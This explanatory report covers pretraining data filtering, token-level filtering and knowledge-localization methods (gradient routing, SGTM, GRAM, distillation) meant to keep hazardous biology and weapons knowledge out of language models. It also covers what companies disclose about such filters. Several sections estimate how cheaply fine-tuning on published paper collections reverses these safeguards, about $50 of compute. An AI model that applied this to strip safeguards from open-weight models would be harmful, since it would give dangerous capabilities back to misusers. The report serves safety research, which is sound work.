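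Some dangerous abilities don't fit neatly into either category. Breaking into a computer requires both facts about particular software and general programming skill, which a model learns from millions of harmless documents. A filter could remove the facts without removing the skill. Even in biology, a model that reasons well enough might work out some of what the filter removed, a concern already raised in the position papers on unlearning. The *Deep Ignorance* models are far too weak to test this.

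### What it costs to undo the filter

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their main result is limited because 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill for 100 steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost. They argue for filtering because they think good training data will be hard to get. They point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and from this they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and consult experts.

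Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50, in a footnote to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They also found filtering cheap to reverse in their own experiments on protein models. Several of them work at UK AISI or Oxford, so people from two of the three partner institutions are now questioning how durable the safeguard is.

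The estimate depends on how one reads the original paper, which says that the fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about 34 chip-hours. Maiwald and colleagues assume that this total covers all four runs, and allow close to 10 chip-hours for one full run, at $5 per chip-hour. If the 17 hours were for a single run, that run would cost about $170.

The lower figure is probably right. Training one of the models on 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 chip-hours on H100s, an earlier chip with similar speed. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1,800 times fewer than that, so at the same rate it should have taken just under nine chip-hours and cost about $43.

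But this money doesn't buy a complete reversal. Maiwald and colleagues describe the run as recovering the lost performance, although in the original study the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one when the run ended. Nobody has reported what it would cost to close the rest of the gap. More computing would be cheap, but the run had already gone through the WMDP papers twice, and a third or fourth pass might improve the model less than new material would.

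The cost of the data is much harder to estimate. The $200,000 covered questions and documents in three fields. Biology had 37% of the original questions, so its share would be about $73,000 if every question cost the same. At that price, the data would cost about 1,500 times as much as the computing. However, much of the money must have gone on writing questions and having specialists and lawyers check them, and an attacker wouldn't need the questions. The papers already existed, so the expense for an attacker is in knowing which ones to choose.

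The WMDP consortium has already made that choice for the knowledge that the study measured, and published its collection of biology papers. A person who has the collection could partly undo the filter for about the price of a restaurant meal. The $200,000 is relevant only to knowledge for which no such collection exists, including the most dangerous knowledge, which the filter is ultimately meant to keep out. O'Brien and colleagues expect a collection of truly hazardous documents to be harder to assemble than WMDP's, but acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort relates to the result. An attacker might need thousands of documents or only a few dozen good ones.

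The data would plausibly be a real obstacle for many people. Somebody who can pick out the right virology papers already has much of the expertise they would want from the model, and a beginner can't select them. Maiwald and colleagues add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. If so, filtering would protect best against the people who would gain most from an AI system's help.

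However, only one capable person has to retrain the model, since a beginner could then download the result. The need for retraining therefore gives less protection than it would if every attacker had to do it themselves.

An attacker could also choose a different model. In the team's comparison, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 65% of the multiple-choice questions that had no obvious shortcuts, while even the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered only 43%. As long as equally capable unfiltered models are free, nobody needs to spend $50 on repairing a filtered one. Filtering would make a difference only if most developers of strong open-weight models adopted it, and even then attackers could use older unfiltered models until those were too weak to matter.

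The study's claim therefore holds within limits. Filtering withstands accidental damage and attackers with little relevant data, and it lasts much longer than circuit breaking under the same training. It does not stop a competent attacker with a good collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues had claimed only resistance, not robustness, but the headlines about the study did not make that distinction.

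### The released models

The team published 18 models, which EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists with their scores. They include the unfiltered model at the end of training, the filtered versions, models with circuit breaking, two models trained on the false documents, and four from the end of the first phase. For most of the models, the team also released saved copies from earlier in training, up to 101 per model. Researchers can use these to see when a model learned something, or to compare two models that differ only in their data. O'Brien and colleagues also released the new versions of the WMDP biology test.

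EleutherAI hopes others will try to break the filter, compare it with unlearning methods, and study the models' internals to learn how real ignorance differs from suppressed knowledge. The last is difficult with ordinary models because researchers can't be sure what a model never learned. Deep Ignorance provides one model trained on the hazardous documents and others trained with most of them filtered out.

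The models have no other practical use. They tend to repeat themselves, work only in English and don't respond to instructions, so they suit structured tests better than conversation. EleutherAI names no outside projects that have used them, and its page for the unfiltered model showed only 225 downloads in a month, though that count doesn't show who used the model or for what. In the best-documented follow-up, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models instead, to test whether filtering would work in another field.

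## Data filtering inside AI companies

*Deep Ignorance* disclosed nearly everything about its filter except the filtered data. The companies that build the strongest models publish much less, although *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says most of them do some basic data filtering for safety. The most detailed account from a leading developer is an Anthropic blog post from August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Most other public information comes from a sentence or two in model cards.

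### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One of the post's eleven authors, Anjali Gopal, was also a joint second author of the WMDP paper. The team used WMDP first to choose a filter and then to measure its effect.

The filter gives every document a score for harmfulness and removes those above a threshold. The researchers compared several ways of producing the score:

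- *Prompted classifier.* Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, reads a written set of rules about CBRN content and flags documents that break them.
- *Fine-tuned classifier.* A much smaller language model learns the distinction from labeled examples.
- *Holdout loss.* Two models read the same document, one of them specialized in CBRN material. If the specialist predicts the text much better than the ordinary model, the document is probably harmful.
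- *FastText.* A simple program judges a document by its words and word pairs, at a tiny fraction of the cost of even a small language model.
- *Name matching.* The cheapest method measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of sensitive terms.

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing these methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions served as the harmless documents. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude that does not refuse requests answered WMDP questions. The researchers then gave each classifier an F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy:

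F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, but running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining collection would have cost too much. The researchers instead used the small fine-tuned classifier, which scored 0.94. They also tried combining it with either name matching or the prompted classifier.

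Name matching made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier, which had done best in the first test, made the filter useless, and models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote, and that labeled examples capture what makes a document harmful better than a few written rules can. A high F1 score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work. Anthropic found this out only by training models on the filtered data, which few outside groups can afford to do repeatedly.

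### How much the filter removed

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. For multiple-choice tests, they reported

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

where 25% is the score from guessing. A result of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the model can only guess.

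The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8%, a fall of 2.9 points. Anthropic announced this as a 33% reduction because the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing (a relative score of 0.67). Anthropic reports a margin of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to somewhat under a half.

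Even the weaker filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed more than Anthropic's, eliminating about half of the model's advantage over guessing on WMDP's biology questions. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the projects used different models and data and Anthropic targeted all CBRN weapons. Anthropic also highlighted a threshold at which no harmless skill fell significantly, and a company that accepted some damage to such skills could have filtered more. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the shortcuts that O'Brien and colleagues found in the WMDP questions.

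The tests of harmless skills covered prose, code, mathematics, the general exam MMLU, and the chemistry and biology questions within MMLU. Scores on the chemistry and biology questions are the most likely to suffer, because an overly strict CBRN filter starts to remove ordinary science. The mathematics results were hard to interpret because scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the documents they removed, or the size of the model beyond calling it medium. They also don't say whether Anthropic trained any released version of Claude on filtered data. They left fine-tuning tests to future work, so the post gives no evidence about how long the effect would last under further training.

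### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents must either discard a long, useful web page because of one dangerous paragraph or keep that paragraph with the rest of the page. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. Their paper lists Rathi's affiliations as Anthropic and Stanford and describes Radford as independent. Radford was the first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model.

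One reason for the new method also came from GPT-2, which learned basic French from short fragments in its English training documents. If a model can learn from fragments, a document filter has to remove many mostly harmless pages to catch them all.

The researchers could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The model should lose its medical knowledge but keep its knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. They labeled the tokens as follows:

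1. They took a published sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. This one came from Google's Gemma 2.
2. One Claude model described what each feature responds to, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had about 600.
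3. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
4. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", for example, the whole phrase should count as medical and not just the last word.
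5. This process was too expensive for the full training data, so they used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a small, cheap classifier, which labeled everything else.

The classifier reads each passage forward and backward, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term depending on the words before and after it. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text. ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used to sort documents, reached 0.812 on the same token-labeling task despite being larger.

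### Masking and removal

Rathi and Radford changed the quantity that pretraining makes as small as possible to

L = sum over tokens t of m_t · (−log p(x_t | earlier tokens))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token x_t, and m_t is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others, so the model isn't trained to predict medical text. In this version, called *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the input as context for later tokens. A stricter version, *removal*, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This keeps the medical words out of the input, but the model has to learn from incomplete sentences.

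Both versions of token filtering preserve more of the knowledge a developer wants to keep than document filtering does. When the researchers compared token and document filters that weakened a model's grasp of medical text equally, the token filters did less damage to its grasp of biology.

The effect also grew with size across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford express it as a compute slowdown:

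slowdown = computing power used for the filtered model ÷ computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000 times. Someone training on unfiltered text could therefore match the token-filtered model's knowledge of medicine with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. The gap widens as models grow because unfiltered models improve at medicine much faster than filtered ones.

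The direction of the effect is better established than the figure of 7,000. The models in the study span about two orders of magnitude in computing power, and 7,000 is nearly four, so the researchers seem to have extended their trend line well below the smallest model they trained.

Ordinary tests support the result. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on an Indian and a US medical exam, with little or no loss in other subjects. Their written answers to common health questions were often nonsense; one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. After token filtering, answers were 10 or 20 times less likely to be correct, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses.

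### Does it last, and can the model still refuse?

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. For the largest models, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the WMDP group's unlearning method. It took three times as many after loss masking as after RMU, and one and a half times as many after document filtering. Document filtering's advantage over RMU was much smaller than the results of *Deep Ignorance* might suggest, perhaps because the document filter here let more through. As models grew, the training needed to undo each safeguard shrank as a share of the original training, fastest for RMU.

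Earlier studies had found that filtering out toxic text can make a model harder to control, so Rathi and Radford checked whether filtering out medical text has the same effect. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused health questions and ordinary questions almost equally often.

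They think this is because the model only has to detect unfamiliar words in a question, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. This fits the distinction between knowledge and tendencies that O'Brien and colleagues had proposed. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing between subjects they had never learned, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily give them different rules for different forbidden subjects.

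Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some of the data, even a small increase in errors weakened the filter considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, if the model is large enough to learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but the model loses some general ability.

Medical knowledge is also easier to filter out than weapons knowledge because medicine is a large subject with a recognizable vocabulary, whereas the most dangerous biology may be a small set of facts scattered through ordinary research. A classifier detects text about a subject, which is not always the text that makes a model better at it. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters,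 since 7 billion is small by commercial standards.

Like the WMDP consortium, they suggest separate versions of a closed model for the public and for trusted users. The developer would not need to train two models from scratch. Most of the slowdown appears early in training, so a developer could add the missing material back to a filtered model at a reasonable cost. Doing the same would cost an attacker more, because an attacker has neither the developer's data nor its computers.

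### What companies disclose about released models

The table compares the companies' own accounts. "Not stated" refers to the passage in which a company describes its filter.

| Developer and model | Material removed | Method | Share removed | Test of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | CBRN filters from GPT-4o; several biology datasets cut by about half | Not stated | Comparison with o4-mini found no clear effect of the cut |
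| Google, Gemma 4 | Child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, and content removed for "quality, and safety"; no mention of weapons | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, experimental models (2025) | Information about CBRN weapons | Small fine-tuned classifier that removes whole documents | Not stated | WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |

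OpenAI had the strongest reason to filter, because it can't recall an open-weight model like gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the filter in one sentence. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI also halved the data it used from several biology collections.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data the company had not filtered in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. They conclude that filtering had not produced "easy wins". They also see some reason for hope, since an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

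This is useful evidence against partial filtering, but it is little help in judging the filtering O'Brien and colleagues did. A model trained on half of a collection is still exposed to most of the important facts, because scientific papers repeat one another. The two models also differed in more than their data. The comparison tested halving the biology collections, not the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI has used those filters for at least two models, but neither the card nor the paper reports a test of their effectiveness.

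According to the Gemma 4 card that NVIDIA hosts, Google filtered the training data for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. "Safety" might include weapons knowledge, but the description is too short to tell. The *Beam Model Technical Report* from Reflection AI, an American company, describes filtering for sexual content and personal data, and leaves more tailored detection of particular harms to future training.

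### Meta and Anthropic in 2026

In a post about how it builds and tests its models, Meta says that its protections begin with filtering the training data. Its test results suggest that the filter left in place most of the knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, Muse Spark scored 88.4% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored slightly higher than both on the Virology Capabilities Test.

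On another of SecureBio's tests, which covers human pathogens, Muse Spark scored 55.7%, while the other two scored 63.0% and 64.3%. A filter could have caused that gap, but so could many other differences between the models. Meta may also have removed a much narrower and more dangerous set of documents than any of these tests cover.

Meta judged that Muse Spark, before safeguards, probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. The company's summary of the safeguards lists refusal, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring. The model refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts, more than any of the three rivals in Meta's comparison. The hazardous knowledge therefore appears to remain in the model, which refuses requests for it. Leaving it there can be reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, as Meta did with this model.

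Two of the people responsible for these reports helped create WMDP. Summer Yue, who worked on it at Scale AI, is the contact for the April report. She and Nathaniel Li, the paper's first author, are both contacts for Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a later version that uses the same safeguards. Gopal also contributed to the Anthropic post, so people who helped create the main public test have worked on safety at two of the companies that use it. They know the test's weaknesses better than almost anyone, but their work at these companies leaves fewer outside specialists to check the companies' claims.

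Anthropic's recent documents contain less information about filtering than its 2025 post. In its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its models, Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on "large, diverse datasets". That description doesn't show whether the company now uses its filter for the models it sells.

### Why companies publish so little

Competition partly explains why companies say little about their filtering. Training data is one of the main differences between rival models, so companies keep it secret. The DeepLearning.AI article *Life After Llama* lists Muse Spark's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A company that keeps all of this private would have to make an exception to describe its filter. The copyright risk that EleutherAI mentions also applies, since a detailed account of what a company removed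 could reveal what it had collected.

Companies can describe a filter without describing the data. Anthropic published a comparison of its classifiers, including one combination that failed, without revealing where its documents came from. OpenAI published a disappointing result about its own model. A rival would probably gain little from learning that a filter removed, say, 3% of the documents.

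A better reason for some secrecy is that a list of forbidden terms, or of the documents a filter caught, could lead people to dangerous material. Anthropic did not include its list of sensitive names in the post. But this reason covers only the contents of a filter. Publishing the share of data removed, the error rate, and the scores before and after filtering would not help anyone build a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues published the share of documents their filter flagged in each stage of training, and Rathi and Radford could share their code because their forbidden subject was medicine.

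A third obstacle is the computing power required. To isolate the effect of a filter, a company has to train a second model that differs only in its data. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, about 135 times as many as one *Deep Ignorance* model, and no company is likely to repeat such a run just for a comparison. Training pairs of smaller models is feasible, as Anthropic showed, but Rathi and Radford's results suggest that findings from small models may not accurately predict a filter's effect on a large one.

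The companies' secrecy makes filtering harder for outsiders to evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, calls filtering effective against some unwanted abilities but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as difficulties. The *Deep Ignorance* filter cost little to run, but the public evidence on errors and data quality comes mostly from small models. Companies that have filtered data for large models could help provide the missing evidence, which outside researchers can't afford to produce alone.

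Without that information, a low score on a biology test is also hard to interpret. The model may have scored badly because its developer filtered the data, because it refuses to answer, or because it is weak at biology. The cause matters to anyone deciding whether to release the model's weights.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) does this for Claude Opus 5. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries for completeness. In *Gemma 4*, AIAL reports that Google's summary follows the official template closely but gives it only a C.

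## Fellowship programs and knowledge localization

Filters depend on labels that are never entirely accurate. Knowledge localization is meant to make labeling mistakes matter less. It gathers what a model learns from hazardous text in a part of the model that the developer can delete. The main technique came out of a short research fellowship, and fellows did much of the later work.

### Two fellowship programs

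The mentorship program MATS runs 12-week cohorts in Berkeley, California, and some fellows then continue for 6 to 12 months in London. MATS lists the WMDP paper by Li and colleagues among its research and names Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski as the fellow involved. She was one of dozens of authors, so the listing doesn't make WMDP a MATS project.

Anthropic launched its own program in December 2024, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Fellows work full-time for four months, mentored by Anthropic researchers. Opportunities for Youth's *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* (2026) describes the selection process as an application review, reference checks, technical assessments and interviews. Anthropic expects fellows to work mostly with open models and public tools, with a computing budget of about $15,000 a month. This budget makes it hard to train large models from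 scratch.

According to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research*, Gravityer's copy of an Anthropic announcement, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. The announcement also reports that over 40% of fellows later joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic therefore influences the choice of topics and gets to know potential employees. Fellowships are meant to produce a public paper, and the fellowship teams described below also published their code.

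*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced gradient routing, the main localization technique. Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler were at MATS when they helped develop it. Both also worked on a second MATS project, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), which Cloud led with Alexander Matt Turner.

By the end of 2025, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler were at Anthropic, where they worked with Igor Shilov and Aryo Pradipta Gema. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lists the Anthropic Fellows Program as an affiliation for Shilov and Gema.

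*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), is the most recent project and credits no fellowship. Eight of the eleven people who worked on it were at the software company AE Studio. Cloud and Cem Anil of Anthropic also took part, and Anthropic helped provide computing power.

### How gradient routing works

In ordinary training, a program measures the model's error on a piece of text and works backward through the network. For each weight it calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing changes only the backward part. For each piece of data, the developer supplies a mask, a set of numbers that control how much of the gradient passes through each connection:

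D(v) = sum over units u that v feeds into of α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here D(v) is the routed gradient at unit v, ∂u/∂v is how strongly u responds to v, and α(v,u) is the mask for the connection between them. If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. An α of 0 blocks the gradient through that connection, so that piece of data can't update the weights behind it by that path.

A toy network shows the effect. It multiplies an input of 1 by each of two weights, w₁ and w₂, and adds the results. Both weights start at 0.2, so the network predicts 0.4, but the correct output for some hazardous text is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, the gradient for each weight is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Each training step subtracts half the gradient from the weight. Routing sets α to 0 on the path to w₁ and to 1 on the path to w₂.

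| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction | Prediction after deleting w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary training, one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Routed training, one step | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Routed training, many steps | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Both networks learn the answer. Ordinary training spreads it over the two weights, so deleting w₂ leaves part of it in w₁. Routed training leaves w₁ unchanged by the hazardous text.

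Cloud and colleagues first tried this on images of handwritten digits. Their network compressed each image into 32 numbers and redrew the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

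### Text that the labels miss

A developer who can mark hazardous text could remove it, so localization needs some advantage over filtering. Cloud and colleagues found such an advantage, an effect they call absorption. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the word "California" to one of the numbers that layers pass to each other. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became closely tied to that number.

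Their explanation is that training on the marked text builds useful features in the chosen region, and the model also uses these to predict related unmarked text. This reduces its error on the unmarked text, so training has less to correct elsewhere in the network.

The researchers tested absorption on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the data. They added extra units to the network, routed selected words from these stories to those units, and deleted the units after training. When some forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after both models were retrained on 64 forest stories.

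With complete labels, filtering was the most durable method. Routing damaged the model's performance on other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. Once the researchers corrected for this damage, routing with complete labels was no more durable than unlearning with RMU.

Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of units in the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's error by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then repaired the model with some web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Its error was still 0.18 above the original level on the papers and 0.03 above it on web text. The deletion therefore removed some virology knowledge, but it also harmed the model's performance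 on ordinary text.

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It divides the weights into a part for deletion and a part to keep, and treats three kinds of text differently:

- *Marked hazardous text* updates only the part for deletion.
- *Text that is clearly harmless* passes through the model with that part switched off, so the model learns to work without it.
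- *Uncertain text* updates both parts, as in ordinary training.

When training ends, the developer zeroes the weights in the part of the model marked for deletion. SGTM blocks updates to individual weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues blocked the signals that pass backward between units. SGTM's approach keeps more hazardous knowledge out of the rest of the model and does less damage to harmless skills.

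To measure how much still escapes, the researchers trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. They defined

leakage = Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach the same error ÷ Spanish text the labels missed

The training labels for a model with 64 million parameters missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. The model learned as much from this text as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, so its leakage was about 0.007. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

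This protection made the model somewhat worse at English. When the labels missed only 1% of the Spanish, SGTM still offered a better balance than filtering, but by the end of training its English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through.

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, a model with 254 million parameters, and the topic labels that Wikipedia's classifier assigns to articles. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter, but better at the neighboring subjects than the strict filter. The paper gives both 5% and 6% as the extra computing power SGTM needed to reach the same general ability as ordinary training.

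SGTM's advantage probably depends on how the developer would otherwise filter. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* missed few relevant documents, but only because it flagged many harmless ones. With SGTM, a developer could mark only the obvious cases and leave doubtful documents in the training data.

### Modules for approved users

Localization produces both a full model and a restricted one in a single training run, because the model has the hazardous knowledge until the developer deletes it. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the full model to trusted users, such as people who work on biosecurity.

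Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + … + mₖ · moduleₖ(h)

h is the layer's input, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a marked subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the core (half the time in the main experiments). Never updating the core on this text would isolate the subject better, but would also weaken the model's knowledge of subjects the developer wants to keep. General text trains the core, sometimes with a random module on, so that the core works well with or without one.

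The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With four modules, a developer can offer 16 combinations of subjects from one training run, while filtering would require a separate run for each.

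The researchers measured what a model keeps and loses with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict a text equally well ÷ training the full-data model received

A ratio of 1 means nothing has been lost. The measure is roughly the inverse of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford used for token filtering. The table gives results for 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories sorted by topic.

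| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Filtering, then adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum-entropy unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics look high because predicting a story about aliens depends mostly on knowing English. GRAM's results are close to filtering's in every column, but it loses two points on general text.

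Adapters are a simpler alternative to GRAM. A developer trains one model on filtered data and then trains a small add-on for each sensitive subject. In the larger experiment with real subjects, adapters worked about as well as GRAM when every label was correct. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because adapters tended to interfere with each other.

GRAM also did better when half of the training text had no label. In that test, on models with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two 0.99. A filter that misses half of the dangerous text is very poor, so the gap would probably be smaller in practice.

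A developer who keeps a separate virology module for approved users also has to guard it, because anyone who stole it along with the core would have the full model. The developer would have to delete any such modules before releasing the model's weights openly.

### Results from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared versions that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. As the models grew, both methods removed more of what an ordinary model would have learned about the removed subjects, while general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general language, which also helps them predict specialist text, while larger models learn more subject-specific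 knowledge.

The evidence is most limited for the largest models. The researchers trained the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models only once each, and changed how they combined updates for the larger one. They think this change explains why GRAM retained unexpectedly good virology knowledge at that size. The tests with missing labels stopped at 400 million parameters, so GRAM's main advantage over filtering is unproven at larger sizes.

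All these comparisons of localization with filtering measure how well a model predicts text. SGTM's models were too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP questions. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would strengthen or erode the separation between subjects. They add that GRAM would be complicated to use in commercial training, and that if a dangerous skill and a useful one overlap too much, it may be impossible for any method to separate them.

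### Resistance to retraining

Localization has so far proved about as durable as filtering. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on a mixture that was half biology, until each predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 13 million tokens of biology for the RMU model, 85 million for the weakly filtered model, and 92 million each for the strictly filtered and SGTM models. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token dataset, so undoing SGTM took about two-thirds as much biology text as the dataset contained.

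SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may come from lower general ability rather than better removal. The SGTM model was slightly worse at everything, and a weaker model may need more training to catch up. The SGTM model recovered at the same rate as a weakly filtered model of equal general ability.

Roland and colleagues tested each model by retraining it on about half a million tokens per removed subject, for up to 200 passes. *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues describe their test as a model of a limited attacker and expect more data to bring back part of the knowledge, as it does after filtering.

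Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness against users who paste the dangerous information into the prompt.

### Training a new model on an unlearned one

Filtering and localization both have to begin before pretraining. Lee and colleagues looked for a similarly durable method for existing models. They used distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. Companies often do this to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large model.

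The researchers began with a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean. They trained it to copy a model that had never been trained on Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they then taught both models Korean, the first model learned it much faster. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. Two models can therefore give almost identical outputs while only one still has the knowledge in its weights.

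This suggested a practical method of unlearning the knowledge first and then distilling the result into a new model. The distilled models resisted retraining much better than the unlearned ones, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Results depended on the unlearning step. In a test meant to remove only multiplication and division, RMU reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 62%, and distilling the resulting model worked less well.

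Distilling into an entirely new model is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

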